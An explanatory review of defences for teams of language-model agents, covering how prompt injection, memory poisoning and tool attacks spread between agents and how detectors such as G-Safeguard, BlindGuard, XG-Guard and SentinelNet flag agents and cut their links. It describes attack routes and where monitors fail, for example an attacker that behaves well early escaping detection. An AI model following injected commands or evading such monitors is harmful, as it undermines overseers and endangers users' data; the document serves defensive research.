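# Defending teams of language-model agents by isolating agents or cutting their links, and what it costs in useful work

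## How teams of language-model agents work and how one bad agent misleads the others

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents, each running on a large language model, that work on a task together by exchanging messages. Developers use these teams to write software, solve mathematical problems, translate texts and search documents. Some teams split a job into parts, while in others several agents attempt the same job and compare results. In both arrangements, agents act on what other agents send them, so an attacker who corrupts one agent can mislead others without attacking them directly, a weakness that a single model lacks. Some defences cut a suspect agent's links or take it out of service, much as a network administrator would isolate an infected computer. This can stop bad content from spreading, but it can also deprive the team of work it needed.

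In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) call security in multi-agent systems non-compositional, meaning that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Testing each agent separately is therefore not enough, because safety also depends on which agents read whose messages, and in what order.

### Agents, links and rounds

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that cuts the outgoing links of agents it flags. It describes an agent as having four components: the underlying language model, a role (the standing instructions that make it, say, a programmer or a critic), a memory of earlier exchanges and outside knowledge, and tools such as a search engine or a document reader.

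The communication graph shows the agents as points and the permitted message channels as arrows. An arrow from agent *i* to agent *j* means that *j* reads what *i* writes, and a reply requires a second arrow from *j* to *i*. Four layouts recur in the literature, shown here with five agents and two-way channels.

| Layout | Channels | Number of channels | Most steps between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
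| Chain | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 | 4 | 4 |
| Tree | 1–2, 1–3, 2–4, 2–5 | 4 | 3 |
| Star | 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 1–5 | 4 | 2 |
| Fully connected | every pair | 10 | 1 |

With fewer steps between agents, useful and false information both travel faster. However, *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) compares layouts and finds that none is safest on every task.

Work proceeds in rounds. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NetSafe*, set out a scheme that fits many different systems. In round 0 every agent answers the question alone and gives its reasons. In each later round an agent collects the latest answers and reasons from every agent with an arrow pointing to it, puts them beside the original question and its own previous reply, and writes a new reply:

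reply of *i* in round *t* = model(role of *i*, question, reply of *i* in round *t*−1, replies in round *t*−1 of all agents that send to *i*)

Under this rule, a claim travels one link per round. In Wang and colleagues' setup, each agent waits within a round until the agents that send it messages have finished, so a claim can travel the whole length of a one-way chain in a single round. "Round 3" results from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

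At the end, the system has to produce one answer from many replies. It can take a majority vote, have one agent summarise the others' replies, or use the output of the last agent in the sequence. A majority vote can still produce a good answer when a few replies are bad, but a system that uses the last agent's output has no such protection if that agent goes wrong.

### Teams that share a question and teams that share out a job

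In some teams every agent answers the same question. These agents are interchangeable, so if one drops out, the others still cover the whole task, with one fewer vote. In other teams each agent does a job that no other agent does, and losing one leaves part of the task undone.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested both linear teams and teams in which a higher-level agent sees several versions of an answer. MetaGPT, one of their six systems, imitates a software company with five agents in a line. The researchers made the code engineer faulty, and the test engineer at the end of the line had to work with what it was passed. Another system, MAD, has two debaters and a judge. When one debater is faulty, the judge still has the other's answer to the same question. Linear systems like MetaGPT lost 23.7% of their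 performance on average, compared with 5.5% for systems of MAD's type. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher-level agent. That is plausible, but with only two systems of each type, the experiment cannot rule out other differences between the systems as the cause.

Much of the evidence on cutting links comes from teams of interchangeable agents. Wang and colleagues mostly gave their agents quiz questions and arithmetic problems. They also tested a team with varied roles, but there they measured how well the defence recognised attackers, not whether the team could do its work without them.

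### Three ways to corrupt an agent

Most of these experiments begin with one of three attacks. In prompt injection, the attacker gets instructions into the text that steers the model, either by altering the agent's own instructions or by hiding commands in a web page or file the agent will read. In memory poisoning, the attacker plants false records in the agent's past conversations or in a database it consults, and the agent may then reason sensibly from false premises. A tool attack works through the agent's external tools. For example, a search result contains a command, and the agent carries it out.

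In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the first two attacks produce wrong answers with supporting arguments. Their tool attacks, which draw on a public collection of test cases called InjecAgent, aim instead to cause a harmful action, such as stealing data. Four honest agents can outvote a fifth agent's wrong answer, but they cannot recall an e-mail it has already sent.

Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed in *Prompt Infection* that a malicious instruction in an outside document could copy itself from agent to agent. They used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which newer models have long since overtaken, and compared teams whose members saw the full message history with teams whose members saw only part of it. Partial sharing lowered the attack's success by about 20% but did not stop it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) covered more routes of attack, measuring 14 on a six-agent system. Four defences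 together reduced injection success on that system from 31.2% to 4.2%.

An attack can spread when an agent accepts a false claim and repeats it in its own reply, even without a self-copying instruction.

### One false claim over three rounds

For example, five interchangeable agents might form a chain in which neighbors message each other. All five have the same supplier contract and must say how many days' notice either party has to give to end it. The right answer is 30, but an attacker has planted in agent 2's memory a false record of an amendment that raised the period to 90 days.

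In round 0 each agent answers alone, and only agent 2 writes 90. In round 1 its two neighbours, agents 1 and 3, read its answer. Agent 1 goes back to the contract, finds no amendment and stays at 30. Agent 3 accepts the amendment and switches to 90. In round 2 agent 4 reads agent 3's reply and switches too, and in round 3 agent 5 does the same after reading agent 4's reply.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Share of agents wrong | Majority vote |
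|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20% | 30 (right) |
| 1 | 30 | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 40% | 30 (right) |
| 2 | 30 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 30 | 60% | 90 (wrong) |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 80% | 90 (wrong) |

Agent 2 is the attack agent, the only one whose instructions, memory or tools the attacker corrupted directly. Agents 3, 4 and 5 are infected agents. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as infected in a given round if the attacker does not control it, its reply in round 0 was right and its reply in that round is wrong. An agent that got the question wrong from the start does not count as infected.

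Agent 4 has no link to agent 2. It got the claim from agent 3, and would have got it even if someone had silenced agent 2 after round 1.

Real runs are less tidy but can follow the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues tested undefended teams running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on multiple-choice questions from the CSQA set while the teams were under prompt injection. The share of wrong agents rose from 36.0% in round 1 to 50.2% in round 2 and 59.3% in round 3, while the accuracy of the majority vote fell from 65.3% to 50.3% and then 41.7%. In one highly connected layout tested by Yu and colleagues, a single attacker reduced accuracy from 95.03% to 66.80%.

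The process resembles the way opinions form among people. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) applies the Friedkin–Johnsen model from the social sciences to teams of agents and reports a close match with their behaviour. In its standard form the model treats an opinion as a number *x* and updates it as follows:

*x<sub>i</sub>*(*t*+1) = *s<sub>i</sub>* · Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w<sub>ij</sub>* *x<sub>j</sub>*(*t*) + (1 − *s<sub>i</sub>*) · *x<sub>i</sub>*(0)

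Here *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight that member *i* gives to member *j*, with each member's weights adding up to 1, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is member *i*'s openness to influence, between 0 and 1. A member with *s* = 0 never changes its first opinion. An attack agent that keeps repeating the same claim behaves like such a member, and it pulls the others further towards that claim the more open they are and the more weight they give it. Agent 1 in the contract example also has a low *s*, which is good in its case.

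### Attack success rate and task accuracy

The experiments repeatedly use two measures, attack success rate (ASR) and task accuracy. In most of these studies, ASR is the share of agents that give a wrong or malicious output, so lower is better. Task accuracy is the share of tasks for which the system's final answer is right.

The ASR does not determine whether the team's final answer is right. If three of seven agents are wrong, the ASR is 43%, but a majority vote still returns the right answer as long as the other four agree on it. If a fourth agent is wrong, the ASR rises to 57% and the vote returns a wrong answer, provided the wrong agents agree with one another. The same average ASR over many tasks can also go with very different accuracy. Suppose seven agents work on ten tasks and 30 of their 70 answers are wrong, which is an ASR of 43%. If three agents are wrong on every task, the vote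 can get all ten right. If four are wrong on each of seven tasks, two on an eighth and none on the remaining two, accuracy can fall to 30%, again provided the wrong agents on each task agree. In a system that uses the last agent's output, the task is lost if only that agent is wrong, even though the ASR is just 14%.

The correct vote in the three-of-seven case is also fragile, because it depends on all four honest agents holding firm. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of these systems, that three malicious members in seven exceed the classical limit in distributed computing, where the guarantees hold only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty.

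An ASR that counts every wrong answer also counts ordinary mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' chain of GPT-4o-mini agents, the ASR on CSQA was already 29.06% in round 0 and rose about 17 points, to 45.93%, after three undefended rounds. With GPT-4o on arithmetic word problems, the ASR fell from 14.16% to 10.83% without any defence, probably because the agents corrected more errors than they picked up.

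Yang and colleagues warn against comparing attack success rates (ASR) across studies unless the definitions match, since some studies count agents, others messages and others whole runs. They also want researchers to report useful work separately from security. Zhou and colleagues report a team-level score alongside the ASR. For question-answering, this score is the accuracy of the majority vote. For tool attacks, it counts a case as a success if most of the agents resist. This standard seems too generous for a team whose members can act on their own, because one agent that sends out customer data does harm even if most of the others resist.

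### What a defender can do about a suspect

Suppose a monitor flags agent 2 in the contract example at the end of round 1. The defender can cut agent 2's links to stop it from sending anything further. But agent 1, the only agent that checked the contract, is connected to the rest of the team only through agent 2, so it loses contact with them while agent 3 keeps repeating the claim. The defender could instead quarantine both suspects, pausing agents 2 and 3 and holding their outputs and pending actions until someone has examined them. The team would then wait or continue with three members. Repair would keep the chain intact. The defender would replace agent 2 or clean its memory, and correct agent 3's reply, which requires having the right answer or being able to find it.

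The defender can also let the team carry on, since the alarm may be false. Three of the five agents are still right, so an immediate vote would return the correct answer of 30 days, but after two more rounds of discussion the vote would return 90. A specialised team may have no vote to fall back on, and if agent 2 were its only programmer, cutting it off would leave the tester with nothing to test.

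## Deciding which agents to distrust

The monitor in the contract example had to identify agent 2 without being given the correct answer, 30 days. If a monitor already had the answer, the team would be unnecessary. Detectors for these teams therefore examine what each agent writes and how its messages compare with the others'. They score each agent, and the defender acts on the agents with the worst scores.

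### From messages to a probability

The detector in G-Safeguard, the link-cutting defence by Wang and colleagues, runs at the end of every round. It first uses a text-embedding model, a small language model that maps a passage to a fixed-length list of numbers (a vector), to embed each agent's latest reply together with its earlier ones. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The detector also embeds every message sent over each link, and a learned function merges the messages on one link into a single vector. This produces a communication graph with a vector attached to every agent and every link.

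A graph neural network then updates each agent's record using the records of the agents that send to it:

new record of *i* = COMB(old record of *i*, AGGR of ψ(old record of *j*, record of the link from *j* to *i*) over all agents *j* that send to *i*)

or, in symbols, for layer *l* of the network:

*h<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(*l*)</sup> = COMB( *h<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(*l*−1)</sup>, AGGR{ ψ( *h<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(*l*−1)</sup>, *e<sub>ij</sub>* ) : *j* sends to *i* } )

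Here ψ blends a neighbour's record with the record of the link it used, AGGR pools the results from all the neighbours, and COMB merges the pool with the agent's own record. One layer brings in information from direct neighbours, and a second adds information from their neighbours. Neighbours' records matter because a reply of "90 days" about a contract looks ordinary by itself and odd only beside the reply of another agent that read the same contract and wrote 30.

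After the last layer *L*, a classifier turns each record into a probability that the agent is under attack:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = σ( *f*( *h<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(*L*)</sup> ) ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

The learned function *f* reduces the record to one number, and σ converts that number to a probability between 0 and 1. For example, 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12.

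### Training on known attacks

All these functions contain adjustable weights, and to set them Wang and colleagues needed conversations in which they knew who the attackers were. They produced their own with teams of GPT-4o-mini agents. For prompt injection they drew 800 combinations of question and layout, told some agents to mislead the rest, and recorded what everyone wrote. Each agent then had a label *y*, equal to 1 if it was under attack and 0 if not. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible on average over agents and rounds:

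loss = −[ *y* · log *p* + (1 − *y*) · log(1 − *p*) ]

An attack agent that gets a 0.9 probability of being an attacker adds 0.11 to the loss, while one that gets 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

The labels hide a difficulty. Wang and colleagues describe the set of attacked agents as one that grows as bad content spreads, which puts agent 3 of the contract example in the same class as agent 2 once it has repeated the false claim. (Zhou and colleagues' INFA-GUARD sorts agents into three classes instead, with infected agents in a class of their own.)

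The trained detector worked fairly well on other language models. Under memory attacks it did worst on teams running GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, where most recognition accuracies still exceeded 75%. In the team with varied roles, built on the CAMEL framework, it recognised attackers with over 80% accuracy. Wang and colleagues also trained a detector on eight-agent teams and ran it, without retraining, on teams of 20 to 80 agents. They give no false-positive rate, so it is unclear how many honest agents the detector flagged.

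Detectors trained on labelled attacks have more trouble with new kinds of attack, so defenders who rely on them have to guess which attacks will come. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on memory poisoning. Its AUC (area under the curve) was between 59.56% and 64.00%, depending on the layout. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack agent gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one, so random guessing would give 50%. In their main comparison, where G-Safeguard had labelled attack data to learn from, it scored 93.78% to 96.44%. Miao and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but a drop this large is hard to dismiss.

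### Learning from honest conversations alone

BlindGuard, the rival method, needs no attack examples. Its training data are conversations among honest agents, and it makes its own stand-ins for attackers by disturbing the vectors of some of those agents:

disturbed vector = *x* + α · ‖*x*‖ · (random direction)

With α = 0.8, the setting that Miao and colleagues used throughout, the disturbance is 80% as long as the original vector and can point anywhere. For each agent the detector joins three vectors: the agent's own, an average over its neighbours and an average over the whole team. A small neural network compresses the three into one record, and training pulls the records of honest agents together while pushing the disturbed ones away. In use, the suspicion score is simply the agent's average dissimilarity from the team:

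*s<sub>i</sub>* = −(1/*N*) · Σ<sub>*j*</sub> similarity(*z<sub>i</sub>*, *z<sub>j</sub>*)

where *N* is the number of agents and *z<sub>i</sub>* is the compressed record of agent *i*.

The method assumes that most of the team is honest. In round 0 of the contract example, this helps the defender because only agent 2 writes 90. By round 3, the odd one out is agent 1, the only agent that is still right. Such a detector therefore has to act early, before most agents accept the false claim.

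In tests with GPT-4o-mini, BlindGuard's AUC ranged from about 60% on arithmetic problems in a tree layout to about 94% on tool attacks in a star layout. Part of this performance comes from the embedding model rather than the training. When Miao and colleagues applied the same score to the raw embeddings, without training, the AUC under memory attacks on CSQA was only 1 to 5 points lower. Under prompt injection in the random layout, the raw embeddings did slightly better than BlindGuard (77.78% against 75.11%).

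Honest agents can also look unusual. In one test question, agents had to work out the chance that a pupil would have to hand in his homework the next day. Some honest agents looked like outliers because they gave only a calculation or added their own assumption about whether a substitute teacher would collect the homework. The problem could be worse in a team that divides up a job, because a programmer and a tester are supposed to write different things.

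In another case, BlindGuard flagged the honest agent at the centre of a star-shaped network after one of the outer agents had sent it a wrong answer. Miao and colleagues count this as a false positive, but cutting the centre's outgoing links stopped the wrong answer from spreading. Flagging the centre was a mistake only if the detector is meant to find the source of an attack rather than any agent that passes it on.

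A detector that represents a whole reply as one vector can also miss a short malicious phrase in a page of harmless text. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with XG-Guard, which embeds each token (a word or piece of a word) as well as the full reply. It too learns only from honest conversations. At both levels, it averages the embeddings across the team to get the conversation's theme, then scores each agent by its distance from that theme. In training, it learns to tell whether an agent is being compared with the theme of its own conversation or that of a different one.

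The two scores can disagree, because a few striking words may drag the word-level theme towards the attacker. XG-Guard therefore puts both scores on a common scale and weights the word-level score by its covariance with the reply-level score, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together:

final score = reply score + Cov(reply score, word score) · word score

This weighting is essential. On tool attacks in a tree layout, the full method reached an AUC of 99.56%. With a plain average of the two scores, the AUC fell to 48.27%, slightly worse than guessing, and without the word level it fell to 90.67%. A human reviewer can also use the word-level scores to see which words raised the alarm. In one tool attack, the scores highlighted "find the personal details", although they sometimes highlight punctuation marks too.

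Pan and colleagues report AUCs of 87.11% and 89.78% for XG-Guard against prompt injection on CSQA, although they write that its AUC exceeds 90% in every setting. XG-Guard still beat BlindGuard in all 24 combinations of layout and attack they tested.

### Scoring each reply for credit

Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, drop the graph. Some or all of the agents run their own copy of a scoring model, a fine-tuned version of the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and use it to rate every reply they receive. The model reads the question, a summary of the debate so far and the reply, and returns a credit score. Feng and Pan trained it on more than 100,000 pairs of replies from three kinds of simulated attack. In each pair one reply was sound and the other was wrong or manipulative, and the main part of the training loss was:

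loss = −log σ( score of the sound reply − score of the bad reply )

The first term depends only on the difference between the scores, so the model learns to rank replies to the same question. A second term compares the sound reply with a reference answer so that the ranking reflects factual accuracy. After each round, an agent running the model blacklists the *k* lowest-scoring members and ignores them for the rest of the debate.

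Because the training rewards correctness, an honest agent that makes a mistake can lose credit just as an attacker does. That may be acceptable in a quiz, where a wrong answer is unhelpful whoever gives it. Some agent also always ranks last, so with *k* = 1, an agent running SentinelNet blacklists another after the first round even if every reply was good. Over three rounds, it can lose up to three honest agents this way.

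Feng and Pan report both kinds of error for SentinelNet. They tested it on teams of five honest and three malicious agents, using six sets of questions and six attacks, three of which were not in the training data. SentinelNet missed 9–14% of the malicious agents and wrongly flagged 8–13% of the honest ones. Its overall accuracy was between 85.9% and 92.1%, which does not match the abstract's claim of detection "close to 100%" within two rounds.

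In the same tests, G-Safeguard classified only 68–73% of agents correctly. A detector that labelled every agent honest would have scored 62.5%, because five of the eight agents were honest. G-Safeguard did much better in the tests by Pan and colleagues, where its AUCs were near-perfect. The different attacks and measures probably both contribute to the gap.

| Detector | Trained on | AUC in Pan and colleagues' tests | Attackers caught, in the developers' tests | False-positive rate, in the developers' tests |
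|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Conversations with labelled attackers | 95.1–100% | Accuracy mostly above 75% | Not given |
| BlindGuard | Honest conversations, with artificial noise | 56.0–94.2% | Not given | Not given |
| XG-Guard | Honest conversations | 87.1–99.6% | Not given | Not given |
| SentinelNet | Over 100,000 pairs from simulated attacks | Not tested | 86–91% | 8–13% |

Attackers who adapt to a detector can lower its accuracy, so all these figures are best read as results against attackers who were not trying to evade the detector being tested.

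### Where to draw the line

An AUC describes how well a detector ranks agents, but a defender also has to decide how suspicious an agent must look before losing its place in the team. Suppose a detector gives the three attack agents in a team of eight the scores 0.92, 0.74 and 0.35, and gives the five honest agents 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Of the 15 possible pairs of an attacker and an honest agent, the attacker has the higher score in 13, which makes the AUC 87%. That one AUC is compatible with very different outcomes:

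| Threshold | Attack agents caught | Honest agents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.70 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.30 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

Lowering the threshold catches more attackers and costs more honest agents. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold follows from the cost of each error. Flagging an agent with probability *p* of being an attacker has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of losing an honest agent. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of missing an attacker. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

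*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing an attacker does nine times as much damage as isolating an honest agent, the threshold should be 0.1. A low threshold suits a team that can send money or delete files. If a team has only one programmer, there is reason to set the threshold higher, at least for that agent.

The tests of BlindGuard and XG-Guard mostly avoid this choice by always flagging the three most suspicious agents. Miao and colleagues' tests also have exactly three attackers, so the detector flags one honest agent for every attacker it misses. In the example above, the rule catches two attackers and flags one honest agent, a false-positive rate of 20%. In practice the defender doesn't know how many attackers there are, and if there are none, the rule flags three honest agents.

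Miao and colleagues say they fixed the number of agents to flag because some detectors would otherwise flag almost every agent. They also tried BlindGuard with a threshold of 0.5. The attack success rate was about the same or slightly lower than with the fixed number in five of eight comparisons. It was clearly higher in the other three, for instance rising from 9.33% to 15.67% under memory attacks in a star layout, so knowing the number of attackers had evidently helped.

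### How false alarms add up

Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, report that T-Guard, their prototype for controlling how agents come to trust one another, blocked 94.8% of the spread of attacks in preliminary experiments. A defence that blocked every message would stop every attack, so judging whether T-Guard is practical also requires knowing how often it blocks honest messages.

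Consider a validator, a component that checks each agent's output before others act on it, which catches 94% of malicious outputs and wrongly flags 3.45% of honest ones. That is a much lower false-positive rate than SentinelNet's. If the validator checks eight honest agents in each of three rounds, it makes 24 checks, and each has a 96.55% chance of passing without a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

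1 − 0.9655<sup>24</sup> ≈ 0.57

In 57% of runs with no attacker, the validator would flag at least one honest agent. Reducing that to 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.2% per check.

The validator's errors are unlikely to be fully independent from round to round, because an agent whose style looks odd in round 1 will probably look odd in round 2. In the extreme case, the validator makes the same mistakes in every round, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is the same as for a single round, about 24%. Any false alarms then fall on the same honest agent each time, so a defender gains nothing by waiting for a second alarm before acting.

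How much a defender should trust an alarm also depends on how common attacks are. With three attackers among eight agents, as in Feng and Pan's tests, 1,000 checks would cover 375 malicious outputs and 625 honest ones, and the validator would raise about 353 correct alarms and 22 false ones. If only 1% of outputs were malicious, 1,000 checks would produce about 9 correct alarms and 34 false ones, so a defender who removed every flagged agent would remove mostly honest ones.

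## Cutting the links of a flagged agent or group

Once a detector has flagged an agent, the simplest response is to stop the rest of the team from reading its output. The defender only has to change the communication graph before the next round, and can do this without knowing the right answer or having a replacement agent. Published defences differ in which links they cut, how long the cut lasts, and whether they cut off one agent or a whole group.

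### Which links go

G-Safeguard, the defence by Wang and colleagues, removes every outgoing link of a flagged agent:

links in round *t*+1 = links planned for round *t*+1, minus every link whose sender the detector flagged in round *t*

The flagged agent keeps its incoming links, so it still reads its neighbours' replies and writes its own, which they no longer see. This helps if the flag was a mistake or the agent is only infected, because it can still read good answers and correct its own. But an attack agent can also keep reading the conversation and using its tools. Its replies may still count towards the final answer too, since Wang and colleagues compute that answer from the replies of all agents, with no exception for flagged ones. In a system that uses the last agent's output, that agent would still give the team's answer even if it were flagged.

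Miao and colleagues call the cut in BlindGuard "bidirectional edge pruning", which would remove the incoming links as well. Their formula does something else:

links kept = all links from *i* to *j* for which *i* is not flagged

This tests only whether the sender is flagged; a two-way cut would also require that *j* is not flagged. BlindGuard's step-by-step algorithm uses the same one-sided test, and the paper's account of an honest agent flagged at the centre of a star also refers to its outgoing links. As published, BlindGuard and G-Safeguard therefore cut links in the same direction and differ mainly in how they choose which agents to flag. BlindGuard's algorithm also takes the final vote over all agents, including the flagged ones.

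*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) isolates the flagged agent by removing its links in both directions. It represents the conversation as a series of graphs, one for each time step, to track how errors spread. It is also meant to catch hallucinations, false claims that a model makes up without an attacker's help, so it may isolate an agent that nobody has attacked. Isolation stops an attacker from watching the team but also prevents an honest agent from learning that it was wrong.

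The rules also differ in how long a cut lasts. G-Safeguard's formula starts from the links planned for the next round, so an agent that no longer looks suspicious can get its links back. BlindGuard's formula, read literally, makes every cut permanent because it starts from the links left after earlier cuts.

### When a cut separates honest agents

In the five-agent tree from the first table of layouts, agent 2 exchanges messages with agents 1, 4 and 5, and agent 1 also exchanges messages with agent 3. That makes eight one-way links. In this example, the detector flags agent 2.

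G-Safeguard's one-way cut removes the links 2→1, 2→4 and 2→5. Agents 4 and 5 then receive no messages. They can still write to agent 2, but agent 2 cannot pass anything on. Full isolation is a two-way cut that also removes 1→2, 4→2 and 5→2, which affects only agent 2, the flagged agent. Under either rule, agents 1 and 3 can still talk to each other, while 4 and 5 work alone.

Honest agents lose contact with each other when every route between them runs through a flagged agent. How often this happens depends on the layout. If one of five agents is flagged, the other four form six pairs. The table shows how many of those pairs can still exchange messages, directly or through other agents.

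| Layout | Most damaging agent to cut | Pairs left in contact if that agent is cut | Average over all five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | The middle one (3) | 2 of 6 | 4.0 |
| Tree | Agent 2 | 1 of 6 | 4.4 |
| Star | The centre (1) | 0 of 6 | 4.8 |
| Fully connected | Any | 6 of 6 | 6.0 |

A star network does well on average because most of its agents sit at the edge, but a single false alarm at the centre ends all discussion. This happened when BlindGuard flagged the honest centre. The cut blocked all messages between agents, including those that would have spread the wrong answer.

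Splits among the honest agents become common when several agents are flagged and cut off at once. In a chain of eight agents with two-way channels, there are 56 ways to choose three attackers, and the five honest agents stay connected in only four of them. Even with a perfect detector, cutting off the attackers would split the honest agents in the other 52 cases (93%).

### G-Safeguard after three rounds

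Wang and colleagues tested four layouts (chain, tree, star and random) and five language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. All five models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. They tested prompt injection with questions from CSQA (common sense), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). They used one more test set for tool attacks and another for memory poisoning, which makes 100 combinations of model, layout and test set.

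After three rounds, the ASR was lower with the guard than without it in 90 of the 100 combinations, the same in two and higher in eight. The table shows some of the best and worst results.

| Team and test | Round 0, no guard | Round 3, no guard | Round 0, guard | Round 3, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, star, CSQA | 24.68% | 74.37% | 25.31% | 29.06% |
| GPT-4o, random, MMLU | 14.63% | 29.26% | 14.63% | 8.54% |
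| GPT-4o-mini, star, tool attack | 2.67% | 40.18% | 0.89% | 3.57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chain, tool attack | 50.00% | 69.61% | 43.07% | 60.77% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, star, memory attack | 11.70% | 47.20% | 10.53% | 36.16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, star, tool attack | 6.67% | 16.67% | 5.00% | 25.00% |

These percentages evidently exclude the attack agents. GPT-4o teams arranged in a tree started one tool-attack test at 0.00%, which would be impossible if the attackers' outputs counted.

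The guard helped most where undefended teams did worst. On CSQA, it lowered the attack success rate by an average of about 18 points in chains and trees and 25 points in stars and random layouts. Without the guard, the majority vote of teams running DeepSeek-V3 or Llama fell below 50% accuracy in the better-connected layouts. The paper's abstract claims a recovery of "over 40%" for prompt injection, but the recovery reached 40 points in only three of the 60 prompt-injection combinations, all of them with DeepSeek-V3.

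In the star network of DeepSeek-V3 agents, the attack success rate without the guard rose from 24.68% in round 0 to 48.43%, 66.25% and 74.37% in the next three rounds. With the guard, it went from 25.31% to 28.75%, 29.69% and 29.06%. The two runs were about 20 points apart in round 1, the first round in which agents read each other's replies. The guard must therefore have cut the attackers off after round 0, before they had misled anyone. It could detect them that early because the attackers in these tests argue for a wrong answer from the start. An attacker that behaved well until round 2 would not give the detector this early evidence.

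The tool-attack results depend heavily on how Wang and colleagues chose the test cases. They used cases that had failed to fool GPT-4o-mini, so teams running that model started with almost no malicious outputs, and the guard could keep the rate low. Llama agents gave malicious outputs about half the time before reading any teammate's message, probably because they had read and followed the same hidden commands themselves, which cutting links cannot prevent.

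The guard also worked in larger teams. With 65 agents under prompt injection, the ASR after three rounds was 50.77% without the guard and 11.54% with it. This was the largest reduction among the five team sizes, but the 65-agent team also started at 9.62%, while the others started at or close to zero. The guard reduced the ASR from 22.81% to 2.19% with 80 agents and from 25.93% to zero with 20.

### Back to the starting error rate

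Pruning prevented nearly all of the damage from the attack, cutting the share of agents that were wrong at the end from 74.37% to 29.06%. About a quarter of the agents were already wrong before exchanging any messages, so the discussion that remained did not make them any more accurate than they had been alone.

The same comparison is possible for every guarded team, using its own ASR in round 0 and round 3:

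| Question set | Ended with a higher ASR than at the start | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 17 of 20 | 1 | 2 |
| MMLU | 11 of 20 | 1 | 8 |
| GSM8K | 3 of 20 | 3 | 14 |

On CSQA, cutting every link before the first exchange would usually have worked better than pruning, assuming that isolated agents would have kept their first answers. In the random layout with Llama agents, for example, the guarded team's ASR rose from 27.00% to 36.75%. A low ASR therefore does not show that pruning has preserved useful communication.

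The arithmetic results are more encouraging. With Llama in the random layout, the ASR fell from 10.50% to 3.62% under the guard. Some of this drop may come from discussion with the remaining honest agents, and some from another try at the problem, since every agent answers again in each round. Wang and colleagues did not run agents that answered repeatedly without talking, which would have separated the two effects. The attack on GSM8K was also weaker. The attackers were told to contradict the others rather than argue for a particular wrong answer, and no undefended team ended above 20%.

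### When cutting makes things worse

Six of the eight increases in ASR occurred under tool attacks, and four of those six were for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which did worse with the guard in every layout. In the star layout, its ASR after three rounds was 25.00% with the guard and 16.67% without. The main results list DeepSeek-V3 in a chain under tool attack as unchanged at 42.67%, but the paper's appendix gives 50.88% with the guard, which would be a ninth increase.

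Wang and colleagues do not explain the increases. The percentages for Claude in the star layout fit a sample of 120 agent replies, which would make the gap 30 bad replies against 20. A gap that size could be chance in one layout, but chance is less likely to explain increases in all four. If the guard had only missed the attackers, the ASR should have stayed about the same. A more likely cause is that the guard silenced honest agents whose replies would have talked others out of obeying the hidden command.

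Tests by Miao and colleagues show that this can happen. They compared BlindGuard with several general-purpose anomaly detectors, including one called DOMINANT, and cut the outgoing links of the three most suspicious agents each time. Under prompt injection on CSQA, DOMINANT ranked agents worse than random guessing would, with an AUC below 50% in every layout. Cutting its suspects still lowered the ASR:

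| Layout | No defence | DOMINANT (AUC) | BlindGuard (AUC) | G-Safeguard (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 42.33% | 30.33% (47%) | 23.67% (80%) | 19.33% (100%) |
| Tree | 33.00% | 27.00% (45%) | 24.00% (75%) | 18.67% (100%) |
| Star | 50.33% | 38.67% (38%) | 22.00% (86%) | 19.33% (100%) |
| Random | 42.00% | 37.00% (47%) | 30.00% (75%) | 19.00% (99%) |

In the chain, cuts based on a useless ranking lowered the attack success rate by 12 points, compared with roughly 19 for BlindGuard. Even badly chosen cuts sometimes disconnect an attacker, or an honest agent that would have passed on the false answer. A lower attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a defence has found the right agents.

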